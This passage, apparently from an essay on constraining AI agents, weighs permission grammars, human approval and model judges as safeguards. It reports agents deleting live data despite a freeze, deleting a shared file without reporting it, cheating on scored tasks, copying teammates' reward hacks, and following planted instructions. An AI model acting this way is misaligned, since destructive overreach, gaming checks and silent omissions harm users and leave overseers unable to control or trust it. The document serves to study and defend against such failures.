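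The freeze was only an instruction to the model, and the agent's access still let it delete data. A checker could have enforced the freeze by removing every write operation from the permitted language until the freeze ended. So the incident is better evidence that the permitted language was too wide than that checking can't work. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, announced automatic separation of test and live databases, better recovery tools, and a planning-only mode for the agent.

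Other companies have had similar accidents since. Baba Aissa (2026) reports in *« C'est entièrement la faute de ce type »* that an agent erased three months of customer data at PocketOS in nine seconds. The website Reward Hacking in the Wild, which published *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*, has collected 3,607 public reports of agents misbehaving, 622 of them about destructive actions. Nobody has verified these reports, and a language model sorted them into categories, so they don't show how often such accidents happen.

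Controlled tests give a better idea of the frequency. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security startup launched in December 2026, measures how often agents cheat in 25 scenarios based on ordinary tasks. The table combines its figures with others from Eastmoney's *AI 作弊率测试出炉* (2026):

| Model | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
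| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) counts interfering with the scoring and crossing a boundary as cheating, so a strict checker could have blocked some of the cheating it describes. Other cases would be much harder to block. In one, an agent that had to free up space in a shared file store deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting this. Deleting files was the task, so a grammar for the task would have to allow deletions.

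The best models cheat rarely, but an agent that cheats in 0.8% of tasks would still cheat about eight times a day if it ran 1,000 similar tasks daily. The estimates are also imprecise. Faisal gives a range of 1.2% to 7.8% for Claude Opus 5.5.

### Human approval and model judges

A person can consider the purpose of an action, but only with the right information. An employee who sees only a refund of 40 on order 5021 has no more information than the parser. They also need to read the conversation, which would take 6 hours and 40 minutes a day for 200 refunds at two minutes each. Users who face many requests also tend to approve them without much thought, as Anthropic found with Claude Code. The shop would do better to require approval only for unusual refunds, such as those above 50.

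A second language model can read every conversation, but its judgements are unreliable too. Siu and colleagues cite a test in which a detector for planted instructions reduced successful attacks by 86%, but also reduced the share of tasks that agents completed when not under attack from 69.0% to 41.5%. A model that reads the conversation may also follow any instructions an attacker has planted in it.

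Efroni (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, warns that both people and model judges can miss cases where an agent passes a task's checks but violates its intent. Efroni therefore builds known opportunities to cheat into the tasks, so that a program can detect when an agent uses one. This makes testing more reliable, but it doesn't help a shop recognise kinds of misuse nobody planned for.

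Catching one agent's cheat may not stop others from copying it. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran experiments in which agents could see their teammates' work. 34% of agents cheated even after an AI reviewer had rejected a teammate's cheat. If refund calls spread in the same way, a fallible judge would have more chances to make a mistake, while a parser would reject every copy of an invalid call.

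These errors matter less if the judge can only block actions or refer them to staff. Such a judge can't approve anything the fixed rules would have blocked, unlike the model in CARE, the checker for shell commands. In the shop, a judge could hold back a refund of 40 because the customer had only asked about cleaning. If it missed the planted instruction, the shop would lose 40, but the daily limit would still apply.
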